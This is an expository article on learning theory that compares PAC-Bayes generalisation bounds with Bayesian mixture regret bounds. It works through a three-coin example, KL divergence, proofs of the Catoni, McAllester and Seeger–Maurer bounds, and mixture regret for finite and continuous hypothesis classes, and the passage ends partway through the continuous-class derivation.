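# PAC-Bayes bounds and Bayesian mixture regret: the divergences they use, the role of the prior, and which guarantee is tighter

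## Two guarantees for a learner that starts from a prior

PAC-Bayes bounds and Bayesian mixture regret bounds both apply to a learner that starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the hypotheses it might use, and moves to a new distribution once data arrive. A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") limits the learner's error on new data. A mixture regret bound limits how much worse the learner predicts than a forecaster who knew from the start which process generated the data. PAC-Bayes bounds began in statistical learning theory in the late 1990s, with work by John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson and by David McAllester. Mixture regret bounds are older and come from information theory, where researchers wanted a single code that would compress data from an unknown source almost as well as a code built for that source.

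PAC-Bayes bounds and Bayesian mixture regret bounds both have a prior, a posterior and a logarithmic penalty. In *The Universality Lens*, Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025) use a mixture bound to explain why very large neural networks predict well on new data. They argue that their bound differs from PAC-Bayes in the divergence it uses and in how much the prior matters.

A learner needs a prior that favours some functions over others in order to generalize. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with functions that map each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Suppose that one such function maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. Most people would guess that it also maps 0 to 0. A learner whose prior is uniform over all functions would still give each possible value at 0 a probability of 1/19, as it did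 before seeing any data, because the 19¹⁶ functions that fit the three observations split evenly over those 19 values.

### Hypotheses, loss and risk

A forecaster about to watch tosses of a bent coin considers three hypotheses about the probability of heads, θ = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The prior π gives each hypothesis probability one third. The true value, unknown to the forecaster, is θ0 = 0.8. The data S consist of n = 10 tosses, with 7 heads and 3 tails. P_θ is the distribution over outcomes under hypothesis θ.

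A loss function assigns a number to each prediction and outcome, with larger numbers for worse predictions. If the forecaster only calls "heads" or "tails", the natural choice is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong call and 0 for a right one. If the forecaster states probabilities, the usual choice is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 0.8 for heads has a log loss of 0.223 if the coin lands heads and 1.609 if it lands tails.

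The risk of a hypothesis, R(θ), is its expected loss on a fresh example. The empirical risk, r(θ), is its average loss on the training data. Hellström, Durisi and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Bounds*, call the difference between them the generalisation gap, and nobody can compute it from the data alone, because the risk depends on the unknown source. For the coin, under log loss, the numbers are these:

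| Hypothesis θ | Loss on heads | Loss on tails | Empirical risk r(θ) | Risk R(θ) | Bayes posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.609 | 0.223 | 1.194 | 1.332 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.367 |
| 0.8 | 0.223 | 1.609 | 0.639 | 0.500 | 0.631 |

The last column is the Bayes posterior, π(·|S). The forecaster computes it by multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the ten tosses under that hypothesis, then rescaling the products to sum to one.

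Log loss, unlike 0–1 loss, has no upper limit. If the forecaster had included a two-headed coin, θ = 1, that hypothesis would have had infinite loss at the first tail. This matters for PAC-Bayes because most PAC-Bayes bounds apply only to bounded losses, as *Learning under Model Misspecification* (Masegosa, 2019) points out.

### KL divergence

In the table the true hypothesis still has a risk of 0.500. No forecaster can beat that figure on average, since the tosses are random. The fair-coin hypothesis has a risk of 0.693, and the excess, 0.193, is the price of predicting with P_0.5 when P_0.8 generates the data. That excess is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over a finite set of outcomes,

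KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)],

where the sum runs over the outcomes x. For continuous distributions an integral replaces the sum. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q coincide.

The order of the two arguments matters because P alone supplies the weights in the average. For the coin, KL(P_0.8‖P_0.5) is 0.193 and KL(P_0.5‖P_0.8) is 0.223. The difference is small here, but it can be infinite. If the truth is a two-headed coin and the forecast is fifty-fifty, the divergence is ln 2, about 0.693. If the truth is a fair coin and the forecast says heads for certain, the divergence is infinite, because tails comes up half the time and the forecast gave it zero probability. In general, KL(P‖Q) is infinite whenever P puts mass where Q puts none, but Q can put mass where P has none without making the divergence infinite.

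The KL divergences above all compare distributions over data, but the same symbol is also used to compare distributions over parameters. The forecaster's posterior and prior are both distributions over the set {0.2, 0.5, 0.8}, and KL(π(·|S)‖π) = 0.425 measures how far the ten tosses moved the forecaster's beliefs. (The reverse divergence, KL(π‖π(·|S)), is 1.391.) A forecaster could predict well after moving far from the prior, or after barely moving if the prior was already good.

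The divergence over parameters can be infinite even when the divergence over data is zero. Neural networks often have many weight settings that compute the same function. If θ and θ′ are two such settings, the divergence between P_θ and P_θ′ is zero, but the divergence between a distribution concentrated entirely on θ and one concentrated entirely on θ′ is infinite.

### Drawing one hypothesis or averaging them all

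Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon (2022), in *PAC^m-Bayes*, recall one of the earliest Bayesian calculations. In 1781 Pierre-Simon Laplace treated births as tosses of a coin with unknown bias and started from a uniform prior on the bias from 0 to 1. From the birth records he found a probability of about 10⁻⁴² that girls are born at a higher rate than boys. Laplace was estimating a parameter, but machine learning is mostly used for prediction, and a distribution over parameters can yield predictions in more than one way.

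Let ρ be any distribution over hypotheses that the learner chooses after seeing the data. PAC-Bayes authors call ρ a posterior, which Hellström and colleagues explain as a reference to Bayesian statistics, but ρ need not come from Bayes' rule. The forecaster could set ρ equal to π(·|S), or put all the weight on 0.8 because that coin has the lowest empirical risk.

The Gibbs predictor draws one hypothesis at random from ρ and predicts with it, so its risk is the average of R(θ) over ρ. *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2020) describes it as the predictor that PAC-Bayesian theory usually studies. The mixture predictor instead averages the probabilities that all the hypotheses give to the next outcome, weighted by the current Bayes posterior. In *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, Hutter uses such a weighted sum for the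 case where the true distribution is unknown but belongs to a known class. In *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, Alquier (2021) makes much the same distinction between "randomized" and "aggregated" predictors, and notes that PAC-Bayes methods can bound the risk of either.

After the ten tosses, the mixture gives heads a probability of 0.631 × 0.8 + 0.367 × 0.5 + 0.002 × 0.2, or about 0.688. Its expected log loss on the next toss is 0.532, compared with 0.573 for the Gibbs predictor with the same weights.

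The mixture's advantage is no accident of these numbers. The function −ln is convex, meaning that it curves upward, and Jensen's inequality holds that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. For any outcome x and any ρ, therefore,

−ln E_ρ[P_θ(x)] ≤ E_ρ[−ln P_θ(x)].

The left side is the log loss of the averaged forecast, and the right side is the average log loss of the separate forecasts. So for the same weights, the mixture's log loss never exceeds the average, whatever the outcome and whether or not the true model is among the hypotheses. Morningstar and colleagues call the expected value of the left side the predictive risk and that of the right side the inferential risk.

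The size of the gap depends on how much the hypotheses disagree. If every hypothesis with weight under ρ gives x the same probability, the two sides are equal. Masegosa proves a lower bound on the gap in expected loss. The bound is the variance of P_θ(x) under ρ, divided by twice the square of the largest probability any hypothesis gives x, with this ratio averaged over x. For the coin, the bound is about 0.017 and the actual gap is 0.041. Both shrink towards zero as data accumulate and the posterior settles on a single coin.

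An upper bound on the Gibbs predictor's log loss also applies to the mixture if the weights are the same, but a bound on the mixture's log loss guarantees nothing definite about a single draw. In practice, people usually train one network, which is closer to a single draw. Feder and colleagues describe a variant of gradient descent with added noise that samples parameters from the Bayes posterior. Averaging the forecasts of several networks trained this way approximates their mixture, and they suggest that one network may often come close to it.

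### Two questions

PAC-Bayes bounds address how badly a trained predictor can perform on new data. In their most common form, they hold with high probability over the draw of the training data, simultaneously for every choice of ρ. They bound the Gibbs predictor's risk by combining its empirical risk with a penalty that grows with KL(ρ‖π) and shrinks as n grows. The user knows the data, the prior and ρ, and can therefore compute the bound. Alquier gives the example of a risk of at most 0.12 with probability at least 0.99. The 0.99 is a probability over training samples, so bounds computed this way will be false for at most one data set in a hundred.

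Regret, by contrast, measures how much a learner loses by not knowing the true model. *Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing* (2026) defines it on a given sequence of outcomes as the learner's total log loss minus that of the source distribution, and then considers either its expectation or its worst case. On the forecaster's ten tosses, a mixture that updated after every toss would have had a total log loss of 7.028, against 6.390 for someone who knew that θ0 was 0.8. The regret is 0.637. Averaged over all possible runs of ten tosses, it is 0.755. That average is again a KL divergence, this time from the true distribution over whole sequences to the mixture's.

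The upper limit in a mixture regret bound depends on how much prior mass lies on hypotheses close to the truth. In the coin example, θ0 is 0.8, and the prior gives that value a probability of one third. The forecaster does not know θ0, so it cannot tell which prior probability to use in the bound. The bound describes how the method behaves for each possible truth, but does not identify which one holds.

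In the coin example, the forecaster can use the ten tosses alone to compute the Gibbs predictor's empirical risk (0.660 under the Bayes posterior) and the divergence of the posterior from the prior (0.425). The forecaster would also need to know θ0 to compute the Gibbs predictor's risk (0.573), the mixture's risk (0.532) and the average regret (0.755).

A learner can do well on one question and poorly on the other. If the coin were fair, a forecaster who knew it would have no regret but would still suffer a log loss of 0.693 on every toss. Conversely, a learner may have a certificate of 0.12 when a better method could have reached 0.01 with the same hypotheses. Alquier draws the same distinction within PAC-Bayes theory. The most familiar bounds are "empirical" and give a certificate that can be computed from the data. "Oracle" bounds compare the learner with the best hypothesis available,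 and they cannot be computed because they contain quantities that nobody can observe.

### The contrast drawn in 2025

Feder and colleagues briefly compare their work with PAC-Bayes in their introduction. They acknowledge that both approaches have a prior and a posterior over parameters and that KL divergence is central to both. They write that the prior in PAC-Bayes bounds is crucial for encoding prior knowledge and affects how tight the bound is, whereas their own approach puts less emphasis on the particular choice of prior. Elsewhere in the paper, they recommend a prior that is uniform or nearly so. They also say that PAC-Bayes bounds involve the KL divergence between posterior and prior, while "our bound features the KL divergence between the true hypothesis and the posterior". They attribute this difference to their use of log loss.

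Both points are claims about which terms appear in the formulas. The quoted phrase also needs some explanation, because KL divergence is defined only for two distributions over the same set, while a hypothesis is a distribution over data and a posterior is a distribution over parameters.

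## How a PAC-Bayes bound works

The divergence in a PAC-Bayes bound, KL(ρ‖π), compares two distributions over hypotheses, and it enters at a single step of a short proof. Alquier gives the proof for a bound that goes back to the statistician Olivier Catoni. Suppose that the n training examples are independent draws from one source and that the loss always lies between 0 and some number C. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, every distribution ρ satisfies

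E_ρ[R(θ)] ≤ E_ρ[r(θ)] + ηC²/8 + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)) / (ηn).

Here δ is the failure probability the user will tolerate, and η is a positive number the user fixes before seeing the data.

### The proof

Take one hypothesis θ. Its empirical risk r(θ) is an average of n independent losses, so it should usually lie close to the risk R(θ). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of bounded independent quantities, makes this precise:

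E_S[exp(ηn(R(θ) − r(θ)))] ≤ exp(η²nC²/8),

where E_S is the average over training samples. The exponential is enormous for samples on which θ looks much better than it is, so a modest average means that such samples are rare.

The inequality holds for each θ separately, and therefore also on average when θ comes from the prior. Swapping the order of the two averages gives

E_S[E_π[exp(ηn(R(θ) − r(θ)))]] ≤ exp(η²nC²/8).

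The swap is valid only if the prior does not depend on S. A prior built from S could put its mass on the hypotheses whose empirical risk happens to be too low on that sample. The inner average could then be huge for every sample, and Hoeffding's inequality would not prevent this.

The inner average is now a single positive number that depends only on S. By Markov's inequality, a positive random quantity exceeds its mean divided by δ with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ,

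ln E_π[exp(ηn(R(θ) − r(θ)))] ≤ η²nC²/8 + ln(1/δ).

So far ρ has played no part. It comes in through a change of measure, which turns an average under π into an average under ρ. For any function h of the hypothesis,

ln E_π[exp(h)] ≥ ln E_ρ[exp(h − ln(ρ/π))] ≥ E_ρ[h] − KL(ρ‖π).

The first step multiplies and divides by ρ, dropping any hypotheses to which ρ gives no weight. The second applies Jensen's inequality, which leaves the average of ln(ρ/π) under ρ. This average is KL(ρ‖π) by definition. Setting h = ηn(R(θ) − r(θ)), combining the result with the previous line and dividing by ηn gives the bound.

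This step also determines the direction of the divergence. The bound is on the average risk under ρ, so the logarithm in the divergence is also averaged under ρ. If ρ puts mass where π has none, the divergence is infinite and the bound is useless.

The bound holds for all ρ at once because the only random event in the proof comes from Markov's inequality and involves π but not ρ. The change of measure is algebra and works for any ρ. A user can therefore look at the data, try a thousand distributions and keep the one with the smallest bound, without correcting for the search.

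For the three coin hypotheses under log loss, the largest possible loss is C = 1.609. With η = 1, δ = 0.05 and the Bayes posterior as ρ, the bound after ten tosses is 0.660 + 0.324 + 0.342 = 1.326. The true risk is 0.573, and always predicting fifty-fifty guarantees a loss of 0.693, so the bound is useless here. After 1,000 tosses, the posterior would typically have nearly all its mass on 0.8. KL(ρ‖π) would then be about ln 3, or 1.099, and with η = 0.11 the two penalty terms would add up to only 0.073.

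### The best ρ for the linear bound

Once η is fixed, ρ affects the bound only through E_ρ[r(θ)] + KL(ρ‖π)/(ηn). The distribution that minimises this sum is the Gibbs posterior,

ρ*(θ) ∝ π(θ) exp(−ηn r(θ)).

To see why, write out KL(ρ‖ρ*). It equals ηn times the sum above, plus a constant that does not involve ρ. Since a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments coincide, the sum is smallest at ρ = ρ*. (The Gibbs predictor, despite its name, can draw from any ρ, including but not only this one.)

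A small η keeps the Gibbs posterior close to the prior, and a very large η concentrates it on the hypotheses with the lowest empirical risk. Under log loss with η = 1, the factor exp(−n r(θ)) is the likelihood, so the Gibbs posterior is the ordinary Bayes posterior. In the coin example, the sum is then 0.703. Keeping the prior would give 0.842. Putting all the weight on 0.8 would give 0.749, because the lower empirical risk does not make up for the larger divergence.

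Choosing η is harder because the best value depends on ρ, and therefore on the data, but the proof requires a value fixed beforehand. Alquier lists m candidate values in advance, applies the bound to each with failure probability δ/m, and uses the lowest resulting bound. This replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(m/δ). If the candidates for ηn grow geometrically from 1 to n, there are about ln n of them, so the extra term, ln m, is about ln ln n, which is less than 3 even for a million examples.

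### Why a single point can cost infinity

Suppose the class is finite and ρ puts all its mass on one hypothesis θ. Then KL(ρ‖π) = ln(1/π(θ)), which equals ln M for a uniform prior over M hypotheses. The best η gives R(θ) ≤ r(θ) + C√(ln(M/δ)/(2n)), the classical result for picking one of M predictors. In Alquier's example, the best of 100 classifiers has an error rate of 0.26 on 1,000 examples, and its true error rate is at most 0.322 with probability at least 0.95.

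In a continuous class, a single point normally has prior probability zero, which makes the divergence ln(1/0) infinite, so the learner has to spread ρ over a region. If ρ is the prior restricted to a region A and rescaled, the divergence is ln(1/π(A)), which is finite whenever A has positive prior probability.

Gaussian distributions, the usual choice for neural networks, show how the cost grows. Let the prior have mean m0 and let ρ have mean m, both in d dimensions with the same variance σ² in every direction. The normalising constants cancel, so

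ln(ρ(θ)/π(θ)) = (‖θ − m0‖² − ‖θ − m‖²) / (2σ²).

Under ρ, the average of ‖θ − m0‖² is ‖m − m0‖² + dσ², and the average of ‖θ − m‖² is dσ². The divergence is therefore ‖m − m0‖²/(2σ²). It depends on how far the mean has moved, in units of the prior's width, and not separately on the number of parameters.

That changes when ρ is narrower than the prior. If ρ has variance s², the divergence gains the term

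(d/2)(s²/σ² + ln(σ²/s²) − 1),

which is zero at s = σ and goes to infinity as s shrinks to zero. Once s is small, each further halving adds about 0.69d, or 690,000 for a network with a million weights. But a wide ρ includes worse parameter values. Alquier works out the trade-off for a loss that changes by at most L times the distance moved in parameter space, so that spreading ρ raises the average empirical risk by at most Ls√d. With s = σ/√n that increase shrinks like 1/√n, and the cost of narrowing ρ is at most (d/2) ln n.

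### The McAllester and Seeger–Maurer forms

A user could avoid the problem of choosing η with a bound that has no η in it. McAllester proved the first such bound for general classes. For the 0–1 loss, with probability at least 1 − δ, every ρ satisfies

E_ρ[R(θ)] ≤ E_ρ[r(θ)] + √[(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + (5/2) ln n + 8) / (2n − 1)].

The square root comes from minimising ηC²/8 + A/(ηn) over η, where A is the divergence plus the confidence term. The logarithm of n and the constant appear because the result holds for every ρ and we don't choose η beforehand.

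Matthias Seeger and John Langford found a tighter form. They measured the distance between empirical risk and risk by the KL divergence between two coins,

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

instead of by subtraction. Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, which first circulated in 2004, sharpened their result to

kl(E_ρ[r(θ)] ‖ E_ρ[R(θ)]) ≤ (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n,

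for any loss between 0 and 1. The two divergences here are different things. The one on the left compares two error rates, and the one on the right compares two distributions over hypotheses.

The proof follows the same steps as before with n·kl(r(θ)‖R(θ)) in the exponent, so only the bound on its exponential moment is new. Maurer first shows that, among losses with a given mean, those that are always 0 or 1 make this moment largest. For these losses, the number of errors k follows a binomial distribution, and the factor exp(n·kl(k/n‖R)) cancels the dependence on R. The moment is therefore a sum that depends only on n and is at most 2√n.

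To get a numerical bound on the risk, the user has to invert this inequality. Let b be the right-hand side and q the empirical risk. The bound is the largest p for which kl(q‖p) ≤ b, which can be found by bisection because kl(q‖p) increases as p moves above q. Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(q − p)², gives a looser bound, p ≤ q + √(b/2), which is a version of McAllester's bound with better constants.

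The table compares the bounds for one of 100 classifiers under a uniform prior, with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. The linear bound uses the best η, which the user can work out in advance because choosing any one classifier gives the same divergence, ln 100.

| Empirical risk | Linear bound | Square-root form | Seeger–Maurer, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.322 | 0.337 | 0.331 |
| 0.05 | 0.112 | 0.127 | 0.091 |
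| 0 | 0.062 | 0.077 | 0.012 |

At an error rate of 0.26, the Seeger–Maurer form is slightly worse than the linear bound because of the extra ln(2√n). With no training errors, it is five times tighter. The error count of a classifier that rarely errs has little variance, and the binary kl reflects this, whereas Hoeffding's inequality assumes the worst-case variance. Alquier quotes a relaxation by Tolstikhin and Seldin, p ≤ q + √(2qb) + 2b. The penalty generally shrinks like 1/√n, but when q = 0 only the last term is left, and it shrinks almost like 1/n. This case matters in practice because large neural networks often fit their training data perfectly.

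Catoni later proved a family of bounds that adapts to low error in a similar way and has no ln(2√n) term. For each η > 0 fixed in advance,

E_ρ[R(θ)] ≤ [1 − exp(−η E_ρ[r(θ)] − (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/n)] / (1 − exp(−η)).

*More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) proves that a strengthened version of Catoni's bound is exactly as tight as the Seeger–Langford bound. For any given data set, the Seeger–Langford bound is therefore a weighted sum of the empirical risk and the penalty, plus an offset, with weights that depend on the data.

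### Whether the extra logarithm is necessary

Maurer reduced the ln(2n) term in earlier versions of the bound to ln(2√n), roughly halving it. With 10,000 examples, a bound that previously held with failure probability 1/100 now holds with failure probability below 1/10,000. Maurer could not explain why the bound should contain this term, but he proved that the exponential moment is at least √n for 0–1 losses, so a more careful estimate of that moment cannot remove it. Other researchers had already reduced the term to ln ln n or eliminated it, but only by multiplying KL(ρ‖π) by a constant greater than one, which loosens the bound overall when the divergence is large.

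In 2002, Langford asked whether the ln(2√n) term can be removed. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, studied a general theorem in which any convex function of the two risks can replace the binary kl. They proved that, on average over data sets, no choice of function gives a smaller bound than the Seeger–Maurer form without ln(2√n). They could not prove that this shortened form is a valid bound. When they trained a small neural network to represent the best convex function, the result came very close to the shortened form, which suggests that the term may be unnecessary at least in some cases. The question was open as of 2021, and the 2023 equivalence with Catoni's bound does not answer it, because it shows only that the two bounds are equally tight.

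The disputed term adds about 0.004 to the right-hand side for 1,000 examples. For 30 examples it adds 0.08, which can matter more than the divergence. Foong and colleagues also compared PAC-Bayes bounds with bounds computed on a held-out test set. If ρ = π, the shortened form is identical to the Chernoff bound, a common test-set bound that is looser than an exact calculation from the binomial distribution. So even if the answer to Langford's question is yes, the PAC-Bayes bound would be looser than the best test-set bound in that case. The exact test-set bound gave the tightest guarantees overall on synthetic classification tasks with 30 or 60 examples, where the prior and the learning algorithm had both been tuned over 80,000 practice tasks. But the test-set method produced a worse predictor. When it used 40% of the data for training and the PAC-Bayes method used 40% to choose the prior,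 the test-set method's actual error was about double.

*Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting* (2023) derives a bound by treating each loss as the outcome of a bet. If a claimed value for the risk is correct, a gambler betting against it cannot expect to make money, so a large profit is evidence that the claim is wrong. In simulations, the bound was tighter than Maurer's when enough random draws were used to approximate the averages. It still uses KL(ρ‖π) as its divergence, and its theoretical guarantee still includes a logarithm of n.

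### From computable bounds to oracle bounds

All the bounds above are computable. To compare the learner with the best available hypothesis, Alquier derives an oracle bound from the linear bound in a few lines.

Replace Markov's inequality with an average over training samples, which removes ln(1/δ). The Gibbs posterior minimises the right-hand side on every sample, so its bound is no larger than the one for any ρ chosen without looking at the data. For such a ρ, the empirical risk averages out to the true risk. Hence

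E_S[E_ρ*[R(θ)]] ≤ min over ρ of { E_ρ[R(θ)] + ηC²/8 + KL(ρ‖π)/(ηn) }.

The right-hand side contains the unknown true risk, but the inequality guarantees that the Gibbs posterior does nearly as well as the best trade-off between low risk and closeness to the prior. With 100 classifiers, a uniform prior and 1,000 examples, a suitable η puts the Gibbs posterior's expected error within 0.048 of the best classifier's. Another version of the bound holds with high probability. It doubles both penalty terms and adds ln(2/δ) to the divergence, because its proof must bound the gap between risk and empirical risk in both directions.

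### Assumptions, and what happens without them

The proof uses independence and boundedness only to apply Hoeffding's inequality. Independence lets the exponential moment split into a product with one factor per example, and the limit C bounds each factor. Relaxing either assumption therefore only requires another way to bound the exponential moment.

If the loss is unbounded but sub-Gaussian, meaning its exponential moments are no larger than those of a Gaussian with some standard deviation s, ηs²/2 replaces ηC²/8. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, start from a more general version that keeps the exponential moment in the formula and leaves the user to bound it. They apply it to predictors whose outputs are bounded by a limit that depends on the weights. The moment is then an average over the prior, so a prior with much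 mass on very large weights can make it infinite.

*Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Kuzborskij, Jun and colleagues, 2024) lists work going back to 2012 that replaces the independence assumption with a martingale condition. Roughly, each new loss must have the right mean given everything before it. The paper's own bound assumes independent data, but it holds at all sample sizes at once, so a user can keep collecting data and stop at any point. To get this, the proof uses Ville's inequality instead of Markov's. Ville's inequality limits the chance that a gambler's wealth in a fair game ever grows by a factor of 1/δ.

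The standard bound also covers only the average risk under ρ, while most people deploy one fixed network. Alquier gives a variant for a single draw from ρ, which replaces KL(ρ‖π), the average of ln(ρ(θ)/π(θ)) under ρ, with the value of that log ratio at the drawn θ. The guarantee is then over both the draw and the data, and Hellström and colleagues note that it applies to one particular ρ rather than to all ρ simultaneously. For the network at the mean of ρ, Lemire Paquin and colleagues identify the exact extra term. It is the difference between the loss at the mean and the average loss under ρ on new data, minus the same difference on training data. They bound this term for smooth losses and networks, and the bound is smaller when the loss surface is flat.

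### Replacing the KL divergence

KL(ρ‖π) comes from one particular change-of-measure inequality, and other inequalities give other divergences. Earlier bounds that used other divergences usually had some drawback. Kuzborskij and colleagues cite a 2018 bound by Alquier and Guedj that uses the χ² divergence, the average squared deviation of ρ/π from 1 under π. This bound works for unbounded losses, but it grows with 1/δ (100 at δ = 0.01) instead of ln(1/δ) (about 4.6).

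Kuzborskij and colleagues avoid that loss by replacing the square root of KL(ρ‖π) in a McAllester-type bound with their ZCP divergence, named after Zhang, Cutkosky and Paschalidis. Ignoring logarithmic factors, ZCP is at most √(KL·TV) + TV, where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that ρ and π give to any event. TV never exceeds 1, so the new bound is never worse than the old one in order of magnitude, though its constants can be larger.

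The gain is large when ρ moves a little mass to somewhere the prior gave almost no probability. Suppose there are two hypotheses, and ρ gives one of them probability 0.1 where the prior gave it 0.1 × e⁻¹⁰⁰. KL(ρ‖π) is then 9.9, although nine tenths of the mass stays where it was. The total variation distance (TV) is 0.1, so the product of KL and TV is only 0.99. But a narrow ρ inside a broad prior, the typical situation for a trained network with many weights, has a TV close to 1, and there the new divergence gains almost nothing. The version of the bound for low error rates also keeps less of the improvement, and the paper leaves open whether a better proof could recover the rest.

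In *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026) derive change-of-measure inequalities for a range of divergences from one principle, the data-processing inequality. Under this principle, reducing each outcome to a yes or no cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. Their method reproduces the best inequality already known for KL and gives tighter ones for several other divergences. Their PAC-Bayes bound covers sub-Gaussian losses and depends only on the logarithm of a power divergence, not on the divergence directly. They write that the practical implications of their generalisation bounds are not yet clear.

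## How a mixture regret bound works

A mixture regret bound is simpler to prove than a PAC-Bayes bound. In its simplest form, the proof uses the fact that a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, and it assumes nothing about where the data come from. A continuous class requires one more step. Bounding a single prediction after training also requires approximations, which are harder to justify.

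### The mixture as a forecaster

Write xⁿ for the outcomes x₁, …, xₙ, and P_θ(xⁿ) for the probability that hypothesis θ gives to the whole sequence. The mixture is the average of these probabilities under the prior,

M(xⁿ) = Σ π(θ) P_θ(xⁿ),

with an integral in place of the sum for a continuous class. The value M(xⁿ) is the marginal likelihood of the data.

This definition seems to need the whole sequence at once, but a forecaster can work out each prediction from the earlier outcomes alone. The probability that M gives to the next outcome is the ratio M(xᵗ)/M(xᵗ⁻¹). Each term P_θ(xᵗ) in the numerator equals P_θ(xᵗ⁻¹) times P_θ(x_t|xᵗ⁻¹), so the ratio is

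M(x_t|xᵗ⁻¹) = Σ π(θ|xᵗ⁻¹) P_θ(x_t|xᵗ⁻¹), with π(θ|xᵗ⁻¹) = π(θ) P_θ(xᵗ⁻¹)/M(xᵗ⁻¹).

The weights are the Bayes posterior after t − 1 outcomes, so predicting each outcome with the posterior-weighted average gives the whole sequence the probability M(xⁿ). With the three coins, the first forecast for heads is 0.5. After one head, the posterior weights on 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, and the forecast rises to 0.62. The product of the two forecasts is 0.31, which is also the average of 0.2², 0.5² and 0.8².

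Since the predictions multiply, their log losses add up to −ln M(xⁿ). The regret on a sequence is then ln[P_θ0(xⁿ)/M(xⁿ)], and its average over sequences from the true model is KL(P_θ0ⁿ‖Mⁿ), where the superscript marks a distribution over sequences of length n. Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources*, use the chain rule to split this divergence into one term per step:

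KL(P_θ0ⁿ‖Mⁿ) = Σ E[KL(P_θ0(·|xᵗ⁻¹)‖M(·|xᵗ⁻¹))],

where the sum runs over t from 1 to n and the average is over the earlier outcomes. For the coins, the first toss contributes 0.193 and the second 0.134. Those two tosses account for over 40% of the expected regret of 0.755 after ten.

The same divergence measures wasted space in data compression. Arithmetic coding, a standard method, turns any step-by-step forecaster into a code. Lattimore and Hutter note that coding with M uses on average at most KL(P_θ0ⁿ‖Mⁿ) + 2 bits more than the theoretical limit, with the divergence measured in bits.

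*The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling* (Barron, Rissanen and Yu, 1998) shows that the mixture is the only forecaster that minimises average regret when θ0 is drawn at random from π. A different forecaster, found by Yuri Shtarkov, minimises regret on the worst sequence. It gives each sequence the highest probability that any hypothesis gives it, divided by the sum of those highest probabilities over all sequences. For the three coins and ten tosses, its regret against the best coin in hindsight is 0.88 on every sequence, while the mixture's regret reaches 1.09 in the worst case, a run of ten heads or ten tails. For smooth classes, the two forecasters are almost the same.

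A more obvious method is to predict with the hypothesis that has fitted best so far. If a coin's bias can be anything from 0 to 1, this forecaster assigns probability 1 to heads after a single head, so its loss is infinite at the first tail. Feder and colleagues recall a general theorem that for any forecaster that is not a mixture, some mixture has expected regret no higher, whichever hypothesis is true.

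### Finite and countable classes

Suppose the class is finite or countable. Since M(xⁿ) is a sum of positive terms, it is at least as large as the single term π(θ)P_θ(xⁿ). Taking logarithms gives

−ln M(xⁿ) ≤ −ln P_θ(xⁿ) + ln(1/π(θ)).

The mixture's total loss exceeds that of hypothesis θ by at most ln(1/π(θ)). Setting θ = θ0 bounds the regret against the true model. The bound holds for every θ and every sequence, so the data do not have to be random. If someone had arranged the ten tosses to alternate between heads and tails, none of the three coins would be the true model. The fair coin would still be the best of them, and the mixture's regret against it would be 0.904, below the bound of ln 3, or 1.099.

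Rearranging Bayes' rule also gives the exact regret, ln[P_θ(xⁿ)/M(xⁿ)] = ln[π(θ|xⁿ)/π(θ)]. The regret against θ is therefore the logarithm of the factor by which the data multiplied θ's probability. On the original ten tosses, the 0.8 coin's probability rose from 0.333 to 0.631, so the regret is 0.637, as before. Against the 0.2 coin the regret is −4.9, because the mixture predicted far better than that coin did. A posterior probability can't exceed one, so the regret can't exceed ln(1/π(θ)).

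The regret bound does not grow with the number of outcomes, n. With a million hypotheses of equal prior probability, the mixture's total regret is at most 13.8, or 0.014 per outcome over a thousand outcomes.

Kakade and Ng, in *Online Bounds for Bayesian Algorithms* (2004), prove a more general statement that also covers continuous classes. Averaging the exact formula over any distribution ρ gives

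−ln M(xⁿ) = E_ρ[−ln P_θ(xⁿ)] + KL(ρ‖π) − KL(ρ‖π(·|xⁿ)).

The last divergence is never negative, so dropping it leaves an upper bound on the mixture's loss. If ρ puts all its mass on one hypothesis θ in a countable class, KL(ρ‖π) equals ln(1/π(θ)), which gives the earlier bound. This bound also holds for any sequence.

### Continuous classes

In a continuous class, ln(1/π(θ0)) is normally infinite, for the same reason that the PAC-Bayes penalty is infinite for a single point. Feder and colleagues replace the point with a neighbourhood. For a tolerance ε², let Θ0 be the set of hypotheses with

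(1/n) KL(P_θ0ⁿ‖P_θⁿ) ≤ ε².

When the outcomes are independent draws from one source, the left side is simply KL(P_θ0‖P_θ).

The proof starts by discarding the part of the mixture that lies outside Θ0. Let M₀ be the mixture over Θ0 alone, with the prior rescaled so that its weights there sum to one. Then M(xⁿ) ≥ π(Θ0) M₀(xⁿ), and therefore

KL(P_θ0ⁿ‖Mⁿ) ≤ ln(1/π(Θ0)) + KL(P_θ0ⁿ‖M₀ⁿ).

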